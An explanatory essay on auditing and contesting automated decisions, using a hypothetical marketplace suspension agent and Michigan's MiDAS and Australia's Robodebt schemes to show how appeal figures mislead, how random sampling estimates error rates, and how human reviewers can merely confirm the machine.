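Collective appeals suit complaints about the rule itself. Diakopoulos notes that contesting a decision can be expensive, and that groups can often gather more information and keep up the pressure for longer. But wrongly suspended sellers rarely know about one another, and the company can't simply publish their names. It could forward an invitation from a sellers' association and let each seller decide whether to reply. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* also advises groups to treat implementation as a separate stage after a victory, because they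 may need to keep pressing until the institution makes the changes.

A company can correct similar cases without waiting for a group to form. When the lens seller wins, the reviewer should check whether anyone else could have the same problem. Her house move is specific to her case, but the agent also treated several refund requests from one faulty batch as separate signs of fraud. The company can use the saved rule versions and data to search for other sellers it suspended over refunds on a single product. It can reopen the clear cases, contact the rest, and pay everyone it wrongly suspended at the same daily rate. Australia's government made no such correction after the tribunal rulings on robo-debt.

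Having to correct similar cases gives the company a reason to reject the first appeal. Upholding the lens seller's complaint would cost it €1,390 if it paid only her, but well over €100,000 if it had to pay a hundred others at the same rate. A reviewer who reports to the person whose budget covers those payments may prefer to call her case exceptional. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to decide whether a mistake affected other sellers, and sellers who lose their appeals should also be able to request that decision.

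## Checking whether objections and appeals work

A marketplace can have a notice, an objection window and an appeal form and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected. To check whether these measures work, an auditor should ask for at least six statistics, each of which can be misleading.

| What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of affected people whom the notice reached in time | A delivered email may go unread, and a login doesn't prove that anyone opened the notice |
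| Share who objected or appealed | A low share can mean few mistakes, or a notice that nobody understood |
| Actions changed before they took effect, and after | Both numbers rise if the agent gets worse, or if reviewers clear everyone who writes in |
| Time to decision | The clock often starts at the appeal, not the action, and undecided cases drop out of the average |
| Interim harm | The operator mostly hears about losses from people who appeal and win |
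| How often human reviewers depart from the agent | A low share fits a good agent and an inattentive reviewer equally well |

The six figures are more useful together. If 4% of suspended sellers objected and only 40% saw the notice in time, then one in ten of those who could have objected did so, a higher rate than the 4% alone suggests. None of the figures measures the agent's error rate, so the auditor has to measure that separately.

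### Sampling the actions that nobody appealed

Suppose the marketplace's agent suspends 5,000 sellers in half a month, 100 of them appeal, and 60 get their shops back. Neither the share of appeals that succeeded (60%) nor the share of suspensions that were reversed (1.2%) is the error rate, though a critic might cite the first as if it were, and the company the second. Sellers decide for themselves whether to appeal, and those who don't aren't all guilty. The reversal rates in Eldridge's case had the same problem.

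To get a better estimate, the company can pick 300 of the 5,000 suspensions at random, whether or not the seller appealed, and investigate each one properly. Suppose 12 turn out to be wrongful, which is 4%. Another 300 would give a slightly different answer, so the auditor should report a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice when errors are rare:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

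Here $\hat p$ is 0.04, $n$ is 300, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The best estimate is therefore 200 wrongful suspensions, of which appeals corrected 60, but the true number could plausibly be between about 115 and 340. That means appeals corrected roughly a sixth to a half of them.

That is imprecise, but it is enough for a decision. In the earlier cost example, a two-day objection window was worthwhile if more than about 1.8% of suspensions were wrongful, and the whole interval lies above that. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would not prove that there were none, because the interval would still reach about 1.3%, which allows for more than 60 wrongful suspensions.

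Somebody has to call the sellers as well as check the company's file. If 30 of the 300 can't be reached, the company shouldn't count them as correctly suspended, since the share of wrongful suspensions in the sample could be anything from 4% to 14%. The sellers the auditor can't reach may well be the same ones who never saw the notice.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Two government systems show what can happen when nobody makes such a check. Both applied fixed rules and were much simpler than today's agents, but they took money from large numbers of people without an official examining each case.

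In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains that MiDAS compared the weeks in which people drew benefits with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign her $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden eight weeks of earnings.

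MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. People who had chosen paperless contact got an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud or eligibility. Others got a letter, and the agency kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned. The program also covered the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check their account.

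The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. One of the possible answers was "I needed the money". Anyone who chose it received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied any intent in answer to the first question. So did anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

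The agency demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. It asked Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who later sued, for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

The error rate comes from the agency's own review, which it reported in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). People had appealed in 4,955 cases and not in 62,784. The agency reviewed all of the second group and reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Together that is about 70%. (The district court put the total at 67,740 "individuals", which is almost exactly the agency's number of cases. The agency counted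 49,910 people.)

The agency reviewed every case that people had not appealed, so self-selection can't explain the 70%. But most of the people it cleared of fraud had been overpaid, without meaning to deceive anyone. The 70% is therefore the error rate for fraud findings, and the rate for overpayments was lower.

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives an earlier, higher figure, a "93 percent failure rate", based on 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had started with cases that the computer decided alone, so the rate was accurate for that batch but too high for the cases as a whole.

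Individual corrections were slow. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two cases. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and cleared him almost ten months after accusing him. Teddy Broe's notice went to an online account he no longer used. The agency ruled against him in July 2014, he wrote to it in April 2015, and it cleared him that November. An auditor who timed the case from his letter would record about seven months, but the ruling against him had stood for nearly sixteen.

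The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation beyond refunds took until January 2024, when a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that only about 3,200 people would share it. The number was so small because the settlement covered only people who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023). It left out people whom the agency had wrongly accused of fraud but who never paid.

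### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched welfare payments against tax records, made a similar mistake over a longer period. Officials averaged a person's income over the tax year and compared the average with what she had reported while on benefits. A student who worked only in the summer would seem to have earned money all year. Peter Whiteford, an Australian professor of public policy, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about this in 2017 and had thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

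Under the law, the relevant figure was the amount a person actually earned in each fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials examined the file and asked employers for that information. Under Robodebt, according to the inquiry's account reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the notice gave people a gross income figure and a period that might not match the dates they had worked. They had to supply details that contradicted it or face a debt, possibly with a 10% penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, which the department had the power to demand itself.

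*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as officials used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or just under A$2,000 each. Those figures measure the harm but don't give an error rate like Michigan's, because they don't include the total number of debts or a fresh calculation for each person. Some of the 381,000 may have owed something, but the government couldn't establish that from an average.

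By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism, but it continued until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's report. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

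### Which figures would have shown the failures early

People appealed in only about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases. The agency could have taken that as a reassuring sign that people in the other 93% accepted the finding, much as a health insurer might when patients rarely appeal.

The number of letters that came back and the share of fraud findings based on people not responding were both available within weeks, and both suggested the opposite. In 2015, the US Department of Labor examined a set of cases and found that most findings of intentional fraud came from questionnaires that people hadn't returned. Examiners later overturned every finding that depended on a failure to respond.

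The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge also grew, peaking at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). But a backlog shows up late, and it can also mean there are too few judges.

A random check would have needed very few cases. If 70% of the findings were wrong, a sample of ten would contain at least three wrongful ones more than 99% of the time. Choosing who does the checking is harder. In the cases where staff had been involved, 72% of the reversals reported by May 2017 happened because the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed as proof of fraud. An inspector who accepted averaging would have passed nearly all of those cases. The inspector therefore has to be free to question the rule, and should check the findings against the law as well as the operator's manual.

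Checking a few dozen sets of real payslips would likewise have exposed the problem with Robodebt. The sums recovered probably looked like success while the scheme ran, but critics had been explaining the fault for almost three years before the government stopped it. More measurement would not have helped much if nobody had to act on it. An operator should decide in advance which result requires stopping the agent, and give somebody outside the team that runs it the power to do so. The marketplace might commit to pausing automatic suspensions if the lower end of the interval exceeds 5%.

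### Would a chance to object beforehand have helped?

On paper, both systems gave people a chance to respond before acting against them, though people usually remember them for acting first and leaving their victims to appeal. MiDAS sent a questionnaire before it made a finding, and the agency had to wait at least 30 days after the finding before it took money.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, relied on this when it ruled for two of the agency's supervisors in 2023. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the judges noted that the agency had sent each of the four remaining plaintiffs a questionnaire and two notices, and had taken nothing from them until months or years later. No earlier case clearly established that this was too little, so the supervisors were immune. The judges did not decide whether the notices met the Constitution's requirements,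 though the district judge had seen "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures did not.

An objection window of any length would not have helped someone like Broe, because he didn't know there was anything to object to. A hold lasting until the agency had actually reached him and a rule against treating silence as evidence would have protected him.

People who did see the notice had trouble responding to it. MiDAS's questionnaire didn't tell them what they had supposedly done, and Robodebt's required records that many had thrown away. An early hearing does little good if the person has to disprove a charge and the operator never had to provide evidence for it.

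Asking people helped when the agency reached them. In the May 2017 figures, 15% of the reversals came after staff contacted a claimant and learned something new, and another 7.5% relied on information that had arrived after the decision. A working objection window is meant to catch these kinds of mistakes. Preventing the mistakes in the larger group, the 72%, required a better rule, which the agency could have adopted without hearing from anybody.

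Michigan's later reforms only partly fit this division. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement under which the agency sends fraud findings by post as well as email and tries to get wage records for particular weeks. The agency also delays collection while an appeal is pending, but this protects only people who appeal.

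### Reviewers who merely confirm the machine

In Michigan, 44% of the decisions that involved a person were reversed, compared with 85% of those the computer made alone. The investigators may not deserve credit for the whole difference, because cases weren't assigned at random. The computer may have decided most of the cases in which the claimant never replied, and these were among the weakest. Even if human involvement did account for the whole difference, 44% is a terrible reversal rate for cases that a trained person had handled.

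The district court's opinion suggests why. Staff who decided cases applied the same "logic trees", or fixed series of if-then questions, as the program did. One of the contractors had recommended automation partly because staff thought finding people guilty of fraud was too punitive and were reluctant to do it. The contractor treated these departures from the result the agency wanted as a fault to remove, although they could have been a warning.

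It was also hard to tell afterwards whether a human had decided anything. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his old paper answers and opened the file, and about four hours later the program moved it from "pending adjudication" to closed. One agency employee testified that she saw no sign of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the case herself. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of findings over the whole period might be automatic in the plaintiffs' sense, yet its review attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer alone. An operator that reports "human review" should have to say what the human looked at and for how long.

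To interpret how often reviewers overrule the agent, the auditor needs to know how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 4% of the marketplace agent's proposed suspensions are wrongful and reviewers reject 1% of all proposals. Even if every rejection is right, they miss three quarters of the wrongful suspensions. If they reject 10%, they are blocking many correct suspensions and may still be missing wrongful ones.

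Two tests can show whether reviewers accept the agent's recommendations because they agree or because they aren't paying attention. The company can give reviewers some files without the agent's recommendation and see whether they reach the same result as colleagues who saw it. It can also add invented files with a known mistake, such as a refund that belongs to a different seller, and count how many of the mistakes reviewers catch. Reviewers should know that some files are invented, but not which ones.

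### What developers publish about their agents

Outside auditors usually have to start from public documents, which describe AI agents' actions much better than remedies. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, the records of what an agent did, but only 6 clearly showed where a checkpoint came before a consequential action. Two showed a means of recovery, and one showed a way for someone to contest an action. That one was Alfrink and colleagues' general framework for contestable AI, which doesn't describe a working agent.

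The low counts partly reflect a strict standard. Another 40 artifacts mentioned checkpoints and another 28 mentioned contestation, but without enough detail to show when they applied. Effects on people other than the user were clearly visible in 30 of the 63 artifacts, so the writers had often noticed these people without describing any procedure for them.

Shi and DiFranzo chose the artifacts deliberately, favouring those with enough detail to examine. One person did the primary coding, and no second coder checked it independently. The audit also covers only what is published, and research papers have little reason to describe how complaints are handled, so it could miss complaints processes that exist.

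A documented control may also fail in practice. Shi and DiFranzo want future studies to distinguish between controls that are documented, controls that researchers see in operation, and controls that change the outcome. Michigan printed the right to appeal on the back of its notices, so anyone reading its documents would have found a clear way to contest a finding of fraud, but Broe's notice was in an account he had stopped opening.
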